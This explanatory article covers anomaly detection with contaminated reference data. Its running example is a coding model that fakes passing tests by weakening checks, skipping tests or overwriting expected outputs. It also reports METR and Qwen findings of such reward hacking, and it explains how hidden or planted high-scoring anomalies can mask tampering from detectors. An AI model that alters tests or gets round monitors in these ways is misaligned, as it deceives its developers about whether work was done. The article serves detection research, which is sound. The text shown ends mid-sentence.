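# Anomaly detection with contaminated reference data and unlabeled untrusted examples

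## What is being detected, and what data is there to learn from?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment, a damaged part on a production line, or an intruder's traffic on a network. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Labeled anomalies are usually scarce or missing, so most detectors learn what normal data looks like and report observations that differ from it. This approach assumes that normal data is available, but often the data already contains unnoticed anomalies and only a few examples can be trusted to be normal.

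### A coding model that alters its tests

Suppose a developer trains a language model to fix bugs. The model receives a code repository and a bug report, edits the code, and earns a reward if a set of tests then passes. In most passing runs the model has fixed the bug, but in some it has altered the tests by weakening a check, marking a failing test to be skipped, or overwriting the expected output. Reviewers have read 200 short, simple passing runs line by line and found no cheating. Nobody has read the other 10,000 passing runs.

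Real models do this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model replaced a scoring function with one that always returned a perfect result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found cheating of this kind in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, a suite of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another suite, RE-Bench, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. METR (2026) detected cheating in OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same agent set-up. METR estimated that the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, or more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered neither estimate robust.

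*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of runs made during training by one of Alibaba's coding models. The reviewer found changes to tests or expected outputs in 3.69% of runs, and changes to the test configuration or environment in 8.25%. Runs with altered tests or outputs passed 47.29% of the time and runs with an altered configuration or environment 41.47%, against 59.99% overall. This means that about 3% of passing runs had the first kind of change and about 6% had the second. These are not confirmed cases of cheating. Changing the version of a software library counts as altering the environment but may be a legitimate part of a repair, and a model that edits a test can also fix the bug.

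### Four data settings

What a detector can learn depends on which of these runs it has and what is known about them. A reference set is a collection of examples used to teach a detector what is normal or to set its alarm threshold. A trusted set contains only examples known to be free of anomalies or tampering. An untrusted pool is unlabeled. Many or most of its examples are ordinary, and some are anomalous.

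| Data setting | What the detector learns from | In the coding case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean normal data only | A reference set without anomalies | The 200 checked runs |
| Contaminated normal data only | A reference set that the detector takes as normal, although a share ε of it is anomalous | The 10,000 unread runs, taken as honest |
| Trusted set plus untrusted pool | Trusted examples, and an unlabeled mixture with a share π of anomalies | The 200 checked runs and the 10,000 unread ones |
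| Any of the above plus a few labeled anomalies | The same data and some known anomalies | The same runs and a few in which a reviewer caught an altered test |

One formula describes the pool:

pool = (1 − π) × ordinary + π × anomalous

"Ordinary" and "anomalous" refer to two probability distributions over runs, and π is the anomaly share. A run drawn from the pool comes from the anomalous distribution with probability π and from the ordinary one otherwise, and no label records which. If 100 of the 10,000 unread runs involved test tampering, π is 0.01.

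A contaminated reference set has the same form, with the contamination rate ε in place of π. We write ε when the detector treats the unread runs as normal, in which case it learns tampering as part of normal behaviour. We write π when the detector also has a trusted set, so that whatever is more common in the pool than among the trusted runs becomes suspect. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning builds on this comparison, which works only as well as the trusted examples match the ordinary part of the pool. In the coding case the reviewers chose simple runs, so complex runs without tampering may also look suspect.

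The literature has no settled names for these settings, and "semi-supervised" needs the most care. According to *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018), Blanchard and colleagues in 2010 used "semi-supervised novelty detection" for a trusted set plus an unlabeled mixture. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) studies the same setting in statistical terms, calling the trusted set a "null sample". In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), "semi-supervised" typically means a few labeled examples of both kinds plus many unlabeled ones, with PU learning as a special case. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar targets, uses the word only for normal data plus a few labeled anomalies, and uses "unsupervised" whether the normal data is clean or contaminated.

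*RoSAS* (2023) cites a line of work in which dozens of labeled anomalies drastically improved detection over unlabeled data alone. Even with these labels, the task is not ordinary two-class classification, because, as *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) points out, the anomalous class includes kinds of example that do not appear in training. For example, the Qwen Team had to keep adding patterns to a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, since a model that improves may discover new shortcuts.

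Contamination can also reduce the effect of labeled anomalies. Many detectors learn to assign low scores to unlabeled data and high scores to labeled anomalies, and these goals conflict when the unlabeled data contains anomalies of the same kind. *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (2024) aims to solve this problem.

### Scores, alarms and rare events

A detector gives each example an anomaly score, a number that is higher for more suspicious examples. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every example that scores above it. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary examples that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also raises the false alarm rate.

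AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate anomalies from ordinary examples, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random ordinary example. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one example from each group, AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, even though their rarity affects how useful an alarm is.

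Take the 10,000 unread runs, suppose that 1% of them tampered, and suppose that a detector catches 90% of the tampered runs at a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 100 tampered runs it flags 90. Of the 9,900 honest runs it flags 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which about 15% are right. In general:

share of alarms that are right = π × catch rate / (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

With the same detector and an anomaly share of 6%, a little over half of the alarms are right. At 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for about half of the alarms to be right. Yet the detector is reasonably good by the usual measure, AUROC, which would be 0.925 (counting ties as half) even if the detector could give only two scores, one for "flag" and one for "pass".

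Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer would have to read only 585 runs instead of 10,000. METR's two methods for spotting cheating by o3 both had a very high false alarm rate, so METR used them only to pick out runs for people to read. A developer who discards every flagged run loses 5% of the honest ones and is left with 10 tampered runs in 9,415, about 0.1%. A 15% rate is less suitable for penalising the model at each alarm, because more than five in six penalties would fall on honest work.

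A run also doesn't belong in a trusted set just because no detector flagged it. METR compared its two methods on runs of an older Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, but one missed two cases that the other found, and the other missed one.

### Tampering that looks like success

A textbook anomaly is visible in the measurements. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the standard example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory measures its widgets and withholds any that are more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Nobody alters a faulty widget's measurements to make them look closer to the average.

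Measurement tampering makes the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. In the coding case, the measurements are the test results, and a tampered run that succeeds passes every test, just as an honest run does. Ruff and colleagues formally define anomalies as points where the probability density of normal data is low. Judged by test results alone, the tampered run falls where that density is highest. METR ran into this limit on HCAST. On RE-Bench it could look for unusually high scores, because cheating often produced them, but no HCAST score can exceed 1 and many of the tasks are pass or fail. The method was useless there, so METR had a language model read the runs instead.

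A run can look strange without having been tampered with, though. Ruff and colleagues describe a distinction that some researchers draw between anomalies and outliers. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly because a different process produced it, while a rare breed of cat is an outlier, an improbable member of the normal class. Their review treats the two as one because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. This is a problem for a developer looking for tampered runs, since an unusual but honest repair is like the rare breed, and a detector may well score it higher than a tampered run.

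Besides the measurements, a detector can use the model's activations, which are the internal numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A developer who has labeled examples of honest and tampered runs could train a probe to tell the two apart. Without labels, the developer can instead fit a distribution to the activations on a reference set and use the distance from it as an anomaly score.

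In 2022, Paul Christiano of ARC first proposed looking for tampering in this way in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In his example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a thief will swap in a fake between two frames or feed the cameras a false image. Christiano planned to collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, find an explanation of how the model's computation leads it to predict the diamond's picture, and check whether that explanation still holds on each new input. If it does not, the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason, and the detector flags the case.

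The task here is mechanistic anomaly detection. An input is anomalous if the model processes it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself looks strange.

Christiano allowed for contamination in the reference cases, using ε for an upper limit on the probability of tampering and other bad explanations among them. Suppose that four mechanisms account for the diamond's appearance in 60%, 38%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the cases, and that ε is 2%. The two rare mechanisms together make up 2%, so both could be tampering, and the detector must flag any new case that rests on either. If one of them is actually honest, its cases become false alarms. Allowing for more contamination therefore means flagging more behaviour that is rare but honest.

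Christiano thought those errors were manageable and worried more about new situations. If no reference case includes a burglary, a clever defence against a burglar is as unfamiliar to the detector as a tampered camera. An honest repair of a hard bug is also unfamiliar if the reviewers have only read easy ones. He suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate, as a possible solution, because a safe diamond explains both readings while a thief has to fake each of them.

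In the interview with Filan, Xu argued that a large clean set keeps false alarms down as long as future inputs come from the same distribution. With a million clean examples, a detector could flag every mechanism absent from those examples and still have a false alarm rate of roughly one in a million. This seems too optimistic where honest behaviour is varied. If 20 of the 200 checked runs each did something found in no other checked run, then about one in ten new honest runs should also do something found in none of the checked runs.

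ARC looked for a mathematical definition of "reason", while Erik Jenner and his collaborators took an experimental approach. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a task with a model, a set of trusted inputs, and untrusted inputs that may be available in training but have no labels. With labels, they note, it would be supervised learning. They also mention failed attempts, a kind of data specific to tampering. The coding case has many of these, since more than half of the Qwen runs with altered tests did not pass, and failure at least brings those runs to a reviewer's attention.

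To test a detector, researchers need to know which examples are anomalous, and natural anomalies of this kind are hard to find. Redwood Research built a benchmark for measurement tampering. Many other tests use backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a planted trigger appears in its input. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) perturb a model's weights slightly and measure whether its loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted examples. They treat the input as anomalous if the correlation is weak. They report an AUROC of at least 0.98 on backdoored language models. They also write that work on the general problem has been rare, and Jenner had already warned that benchmarks with known answers might all represent realistic cases poorly.

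## What do hidden anomalies do to a detector and its alarm threshold?

Unnoticed anomalies in a reference set can distort the detector's model of normal data so much that they no longer stand out. They can also raise the alarm threshold, even when the scores are good.

### Masking and swamping

Suppose a detector measures one quantity for each coding run, such as how long the model spends reading the test files, and rescales it so that honest runs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It flags any run more than three standard deviations from the mean. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the false alarm rate is about 0.27%. The detector easily catches a tampered run with a value of 10.

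Now the developer fits the same detector to unread runs, 10% of which are tampered runs with a value of 10. The mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 3.15. A tampered run is (10 − 1)/3.15 = 2.86 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector does not flag it. Removing flagged runs and refitting is a common way to clean data, but it does not help here because the detector flags almost no runs.

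Moving the anomalies further away doesn't help either. If a share ε of the data sits at distance d from the centre of the ordinary values, then:

mean = εd

variance = (1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)d²

score of an anomaly = (d − εd) / √variance = d × √((1 − ε) / (1 + εd²))

As d grows, the 1 in the last denominator becomes negligible, and the score approaches a ceiling of √((1 − ε)/ε). At a contamination rate of ε = 10%, the ceiling is exactly 3, so a three-sigma rule never catches the anomalies, however extreme they are. The ceiling is 9.9 at 1%, 4.4 at 5% and 2 at 20%.

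This is called masking, which *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a study of insurance data, defines as a failure to identify outliers because they have affected the technique meant to find them. The effect is strongest when the anomalies resemble each other. If half of the tampered runs were at 10 and half at −10, the mean would stay at 0 and each would score 3.03, just enough to trigger an alarm. A model that repeats one shortcut in many runs produces the kind of cluster that is hardest to detect.

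Swamping is the opposite error, in which anomalies make ordinary examples look anomalous. Suppose that 30% of the reference runs are tampered and all have a value of 0. The mean stays at 0, but the standard deviation falls to 0.84, so the three-sigma rule flags honest runs more than 2.51 from the mean. The false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 1.2%, while every tampered run gets the lowest possible score.

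### Estimates that resist extreme values

One remedy for masking is to estimate the centre and spread using methods that extreme values barely affect. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes the aim as finding a fit similar to the one we would have found without the outliers.

The median can replace the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) can replace the standard deviation. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. In the example with 10% of the runs at 10, the median is about 0.14 and the MAD about 1.14, so the tampered runs score roughly 8.6 instead of 2.86. If the tampered runs were at 100, the median and the MAD would not change, and the runs' score would rise to about 87.

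The breakdown point measures this resistance. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, define it as the smallest fraction of observations that one must replace with arbitrary values to make an estimate useless. For the mean, one observation is enough, because moving it far away also moves the mean far away. For the median, it takes about half of the data. An estimate of spread can become useless by growing without limit or by shrinking to zero. The MAD shrinks to zero if more than half of the values are identical. This could easily happen with the number of test files a run changes, which is 0 in most honest runs. Any run that changed a test file would then get an infinite score.

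An estimate can also be badly wrong well before it breaks down. With 40% of the runs at 10, the median is 0.97 and the MAD is 2.88. The tampered runs still score 3.1, but if their value were 5 instead, they would score only 1.4.

The usual mathematical description of such data is the Huber contamination model. It is the mixture formula for the untrusted pool with ε in place of π, and it allows any anomalous distribution. If ε is small enough, a good robust estimate stays close to the right answer for the ordinary data whatever the anomalies look like, but the detector may still miss them. For example, a tampered run with a value of 1 barely shifts the median, but no rule based on distance from the median will pick it out.

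### Many measurements at once

A run has many measurable features, and an unusual combination can be more revealing than any single value. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. It measures how far an example lies from the mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction:

distance(x) = √((x − mean)ᵀ × covariance⁻¹ × (x − mean))

The covariance matrix contains how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two features that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) is at distance 2.1 and the point (2, −2) is at distance 8.9. The second point is farther away because features that normally rise together rarely take opposite values, even though 2 and −2 are each only mildly unusual.

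The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness as the mean and the standard deviation. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Computed from all 13 measured constituents, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the seven wines that stood out clearly in a robust analysis. The outliers also made the correlation between malic acid and proline appear to be −0.37, whereas the robust estimate was 0.10.

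Masking can get worse as the number of features grows. If all anomalies are identical, their Mahalanobis distance has the same ceiling as before, √((1 − ε)/ε), in any number of dimensions. Ordinary examples, however, lie further from the mean when there are more features. With 100 features, a typical ordinary example is at a distance of about 10, and the usual cutoff, chosen to flag 2.5% of normal data, is 11.4. At a contamination rate of 1%, the anomalies' distance is at most 9.9, so they look average. This is a worst case, because real anomalies differ from one another, which adds to their distance. Still, 1% may not be a small amount of contamination for a detector that uses activations.

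The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a robust replacement for the mean and covariance. It looks for the h examples, at least half of the data, that form the tightest cloud, and estimates the centre and spread from those alone. The determinant of the covariance matrix measures how tight the cloud is, since its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the matrix describes. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the FastMCD algorithm searches as follows for data with p features:

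1. Draw p + 1 examples at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every example in the data set from that mean, using that covariance, and keep the h closest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h examples, measure all distances again, and keep the h closest. The determinant can only fall or stay the same.
4. Do this from many random starts, with two rounds of step 3 for each. Continue with the ten best until they stop changing, and choose the one with the smallest determinant.
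5. Rescale the covariance, drop the examples that are now beyond the cutoff, and recompute the mean and covariance from the rest.

The random start is small because a small subset is more likely to contain no anomalies. With two features and 100 examples, 10 of them anomalous, a random subset of three is free of anomalies 73% of the time, compared with about once in 2,000 draws for a random subset of 51.

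The user has to choose h. With h at about half of the data, the MCD tolerates almost 50% contamination, but for two features its estimates of spread before step 5 are only as precise as the ordinary covariance would be with 6% as much clean data. Setting h to three quarters of the data raises this figure to 26% but lowers the tolerated contamination to about 25%. Step 5 recovers much of the lost precision, raising the figure for the smaller h to 45.5% for two features and 82% for ten.

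Two of the method's requirements are hard to meet in the coding case. First, Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per feature, so the 200 checked runs would support fewer than 40 features, and the 10,000 unread ones fewer than 2,000. A single layer of a large language model often has several thousand activations. A regularised version of the MCD can handle more features than examples, or a developer could first reduce the number of features. Second, the method assumes that ordinary data forms a single cloud. If 60% of the honest runs repair Python code and 40% repair JavaScript, the tightest half may contain only Python runs, and the detector may then flag honest JavaScript runs as anomalies. Neural-network detectors can describe more complicated shapes, but they can also learn hidden anomalies as part of the shape.

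### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

Suppose now that the scores are good and the user only has to decide where the alarm should start. A raw score of 17 says nothing about how often honest runs score as high. The user can find out by holding back some reference examples from training and comparing each new score with theirs. The conformal p-value does this:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

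Here n is the number of held-back reference examples. If n is 999 and nine of those examples score at least as high as the new run, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. A user who wants a false alarm rate of at most α flags every run with p ≤ α.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a proof that this works. The new score is ranked together with the n reference scores, highest first. If the new run and the reference runs are all ordinary, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the chance that the p-value is α or less is at most α. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of scores, and it holds even for a poor detector, although a poor detector catches few anomalies.

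It does need the new ordinary examples to be interchangeable with the reference examples. In a test on public particle-physics data, Araz and Spannowsky took their reference events from neighbouring mass ranges, and the classifier's scores depended on mass. Taken at face value, the scores for ordinary background events amounted to an apparent discovery of about 46 standard deviations.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, also point out that the guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets, whereas a user has just one. With 200 clean reference scores and a target of 5%, the real false alarm rate varies between reference sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would not be surprising. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen proportion of reference sets,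 such as 90%, but using them sometimes means catching fewer anomalies.

### What contamination does to the threshold

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference runs are tampered and have the 20 highest scores. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a new run must score above the 50th-highest reference score to raise an alarm. Since 20 of the top 50 runs are tampered, this is the 30th-highest score among the 980 honest runs. A new honest run exceeds it with probability 30/981, or about 3.1%. The false-alarm rate is therefore below the 5% the user asked for, but the threshold is higher than it needs to be, so the detector misses tampered runs that score just below it.

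At a target of 1%, the damage is much greater. To trigger an alarm, a new run must score higher than the 10th-highest reference run, which is a tampered one. If new tampered runs resemble the 20 in the reference set, each has a 10/21 chance of scoring that high, so the detector misses about half of them. With a clean reference set, it would catch them all at a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. The misses with the contaminated set occur even though the detector ranks every tampered run above every honest one, which gives it an AUROC of 1.

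Simple accounting covers the general case. The threshold flags a share α of the reference set. Write c for the share of the hidden anomalies above the threshold and f for the share of ordinary examples above it. Then, apart from small rounding terms:

α = (1 − ε)f + εc, so f = (α − εc) / (1 − ε)

The real false alarm rate f is below the target α whenever c is greater than α. At a target of 5%, for example, the detector has to flag more than 5% of the hidden anomalies, so it only needs to do slightly better than choosing at random.

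Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a version of this for finite reference sets. With n₀ ordinary examples and n₁ anomalies in the reference set, the false alarm rate is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − expected share of the n₁ anomalies at or below the threshold)

In the example with 20 anomalies and a 5% target, the expected share is zero and the bound is again 3.1%. The test is conservative, meaning its false alarm rate is below the target, if the expected share is less than 1 − α. Bashari and colleagues expect this to hold when the detector is reasonably accurate and the anomalies are not adversarial. They also assume that ordinary reference and test examples come from the same distribution, and that the detector was trained on separate data.

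They exclude adversarial anomalies because someone who plants examples can choose ones with low scores. These displace scores from normal examples at the bottom of the reference set, so the threshold ends up too low. The accounting formula limits this harm to a false alarm rate of α/(1 − ε), even if every hidden anomaly scores below the threshold. For a target of 5% and a contamination rate of 10%, that is 5.6%.

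High-scoring examples are a more serious threat to finding tampering, and the theorem does not protect against them. Someone who got 50 runs with extreme scores into the 1,000 reference runs would raise the 5% threshold above every run with a less extreme score. The condition for a conservative test would still hold and there would be almost no false alarms, but the detector would miss almost everything.

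### Cleaning the reference set with a few labels

Deleting the highest-scoring reference examples to remove hidden anomalies also removes honest runs that happen to look odd, which makes honest behaviour seem less varied than it is. In the example, deleting the 50 highest-scoring runs removes the 20 tampered runs and 30 honest ones. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on the remaining runs then has a real false alarm rate of about 7.8%.

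Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, which uses human labels to avoid this error:

1. Score every reference example with the trained detector.
2. Have a person label the m examples with the highest scores.
3. Remove only those that the person identifies as anomalies, and keep the ordinary ones.
4. Compute conformal p-values with the remaining reference set.

In the example, a reviewer would read 50 runs, remove 20 and return 30. The false alarm rate would be almost exactly 5%, and at a target of 1% the detector would catch all the tampered runs. The proof that Label-Trim approximately respects the target requires m to be at most α(n + 1), roughly the number of reference examples above the original threshold. The bound exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1) if the anomalies left in the set still tend to have high scores.

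The researchers tested the method on nine data sets. Three were tables of space shuttle measurements, credit card payments and network connections. The other six used photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection as ordinary data and images from another collection, such as handwritten digits or house numbers, as anomalies. For the image tests they used 3,000 reference examples, 950 ordinary test images and 50 anomalous ones, and repeated each test on 100 random splits. The table gives averages over the six image sets for a target false alarm rate of 1%. The three values in each cell are for contamination rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. Catch rates are relative to the catch rate with the untouched reference set.

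| Treatment of the reference set | False alarm rate | Relative catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left untouched | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Highest scores deleted without labels | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| 50 random examples labeled, only the ordinary ones kept | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| All anomalies removed (impossible in practice) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

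Deleting the highest scores without labels lowers the threshold and breaks the false alarm guarantee, which is the only reason it seems to catch the most anomalies. Label-Trim comes close to the ideal. At 5% contamination, the reference set contains 150 anomalies, so 50 labels can remove at most a third of them. That still recovers most of the lost detections, because the threshold for a 1% false alarm target depends only on about the top 30 scores. A budget of 50 labels exceeds what the proof allows at this target, but the false alarm rate still stayed near 1%. The benefit was smaller at a 3% target, where Label-Trim raised the catch rate by 22% with 5% contamination, compared with 45% for a fully clean set.

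A small clean set did badly because, with at most 50 reference examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no image could count as anomalous at a target of 1%. On this evidence, a developer who can read only 50 runs would do better to read the 50 most suspicious ones in a large reference set than to build a new set from 50 random ones. The 200 checked runs in the coding case allow p-values down to 0.5%, which is just low enough for a 1% target.

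In absolute terms, the detector caught few anomalies. In the test on texture images, at a 1% target, the catch rate with an untouched reference set was 19% at 1% contamination and 12% at 5%. With all anomalies removed from the reference set, it was between 22% and 23% at every contamination rate. Nearly all of the damage was therefore to the threshold. The image detector used a pretrained network and needed the contaminated training data only to cap the network's activations. In the tests on tables, the detector learned directly from contaminated data, and Bashari and colleagues report that it became worse at separating anomalies from ordinary examples as contamination rose. As a result, fewer of the examples that Label-Trim sent for labeling were real anomalies.

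Bashari and colleagues also raised the contamination rate of the tabular datasets to 15% and found the same pattern. In another test, they contaminated the reference set only with anomalies that resembled ordinary data, those below a certain percentile of the anomalies' scores. Label-Trim still kept false alarms near the target and caught more anomalies than using the reference set unchanged. This test is harder, but it used existing anomalies, not ones designed to evade the detector.

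The method also depends on the person labeling the examples. Bashari and colleagues advise treating doubtful examples as ordinary, because this keeps false alarms under control. But this can make tampering harder to find. If a reviewer can't decide whether an edit to a test was a legitimate correction and leaves the run in the reference set, the run's high score helps hide similar runs later. Bashari and colleagues also leave open how to use a small clean set to clean a larger contaminated one without new labels. They suggest that the clean set could calibrate a detector, which would then remove suspicious examples from the larger set, with a correction for ordinary examples removed by mistake. They expect that proving such a method valid may be difficult.

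## How can a detector be trained when its normal data is contaminated?

Label-Trim repairs the alarm threshold, but no threshold helps if the detector has learned to give tampered runs low scores. Several methods try to prevent or correct this without a trusted set, by dropping suspicious examples from the training data, giving them less weight, relabeling them as anomalies, or training as usual and adjusting the scores afterwards.

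### The cost of ignoring contamination

A developer can also train on the contaminated data as if it were clean, which researchers call blind training. The developer hopes a neural network will fit the ordinary examples best because they are the majority.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how much contamination worsens detection in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*. One of their detectors, neural transformation learning (NTL), learns several ways of altering an example so that each altered version stays similar to the original but differs from the other versions. It does this less well for examples unlike its training data, so its training loss can serve as an anomaly score. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, treating one kind of garment as normal and the others as anomalies. With 10% contamination, AUROC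 fell from 0.947 to 0.850.

On 30 tabular data sets, also at 10% contamination, the damage from blind training varied widely. It did not lower the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of alarms that are right, on measurements from the space shuttle, but it lowered the score from 100% to 21% on data about musk molecules. The contamination rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

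### Dropping suspicious examples

The most obvious remedy is iterative refinement, which scores the training examples with the current detector, drops the most suspicious ones, and continues training on the rest. In the version that Qiu and colleagues used for comparison, the user supplies an assumed contamination rate, and the method drops that share of each small batch before each update. It scores all examples again on the next pass, so an example dropped early can return later. In the Fashion-MNIST test, refinement reduced the AUROC loss from 9.7 points to 5.6 (one point is 0.01).

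Refinement fails if masking keeps the anomalies' scores low. Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber (2023), in *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use a different sign of trouble. They ask how much worse a model predicts an example when that example is missing from its training data. An ordinary example has many others like it, so leaving it out should make little difference. An unusual one has no substitutes. Their method works with any detector that uses prediction errors as scores:

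1. Split the training data into overlapping subsets, so that each example is in some subsets and absent from others.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Measure every model's error on every example. To make the models comparable, subtract the model's mean error on its own subset and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Score each example as follows, and drop those with high scores.

score = average error of the models trained without the example − average error of the models trained with it

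Suppose an odd run has an average error of 4 when it is left out and 0.5 when it is included. Its score is the difference, 3.5. A routine run with errors of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.1.

Computing the scores doesn't require an assumed contamination rate, but the user still has to choose a cutoff. Ulmer and colleagues tested the method on sound recordings of fans, pumps, valves and slide rails, and on sensor data from aircraft engines that wear out gradually. They report that it identified the anomalies in the training data about as well as a model trained only on clean data, and often better. It can do better because the score also uses what the models learn from the anomalies. They deliberately left choosing a cutoff and evaluating the final detector to a later study.

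### Relabeling them: Latent Outlier Exposure

Dropping an anomaly from the training data prevents the detector from learning to treat it as normal, but also prevents the detector from learning anything useful from it. Qiu and colleagues propose Latent Outlier Exposure (LOE), which uses suspicious examples to train the detector on what is not normal.

LOE needs two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small. The normal loss is small for examples that the network treats as normal, and the anomaly loss is small for those it treats as anomalous. The simplest case is Deep SVDD, a detector that turns each example into a point and pulls the points towards a centre. If d is the distance from the centre, then:

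normal loss = d²

anomaly loss = 1/d²

Write y = 1 for an anomaly and y = 0 for a normal example. If the labels were known, the network could minimise the total:

total loss = sum over all examples of (1 − y) × normal loss + y × anomaly loss

Nobody knows the labels, so LOE guesses them during training. The user again supplies an assumed contamination rate.

1. Train briefly on all the data as if it were normal.
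2. Take a batch of examples and compute the normal loss minus the anomaly loss for each.
3. Label the examples with the largest differences as anomalies, up to the assumed rate, and label the rest as normal.
4. Keep these labels fixed and adjust the network slightly to reduce the total loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch, guessing the labels afresh each time.

The difference is 9 − 0.11 = 8.89 for a run at distance 3 and 0.25 − 4 = −3.75 for a run at distance 0.5. If LOE labels only the first run as an anomaly, step 4 pushes it further out and pulls the second in. Both kinds of example train the same network, so the push also affects new examples that resemble the first run. LOE scores new data using only the normal loss, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

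If the method uses the whole data set at each step, neither the labeling nor the adjustment increases the total loss, so training converges, though it may converge on the wrong labels. Small batches cause further errors. MHRot, another detector in the tests, learns to recognise the rotation or shift applied to an image, and its batches contained only ten images. At a contamination rate of 10%, about 35% of such batches contain no anomaly, but LOE still has to label one image in each as an anomaly.

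A softer version of LOE reduces the harm from wrong guesses by setting y to 0.5 for suspicious examples. In Deep SVDD, the loss for such an example is half of d² + 1/d², which is smallest at a distance of 1. Training therefore pushes the example outwards only if it is closer than 1. Training still pulls an example at distance 3 inwards, but only about half as hard as it pulls a normal one, so a soft label mainly reduces the weight of distant examples.

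The table shows how many AUROC points each method lost compared with the same detector trained on clean data. MVTec consists of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, some with defects. In the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST tests, the assumed contamination rate matched the true rate.

| Data and detector | Contamination rate | Blind training | Refinement | LOE, hard labels | LOE, soft labels |
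| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, NTL | 10% | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MHRot | 10% | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, NTL | 10% | 9.7 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MHRot | 10% | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| MVTec, NTL | 10% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MVTec, NTL | 20% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

On some of the tabular data sets, LOE did better with contaminated data than the same detector did with clean data, because the hidden anomalies became useful training examples. On thyroid measurements, for example, the F1 score was 77.8% after training on clean data and 82.4% after training with LOE on data with 10% contamination. This gain probably depends on future anomalies resembling past ones, because the researchers made the contamination by adding random noise to anomalies from the test set.

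Hard labels can also make a detector worse than blind training. In surveillance videos of a pedestrian walkway, where the task was to find frames with unusual objects or events, the results were:

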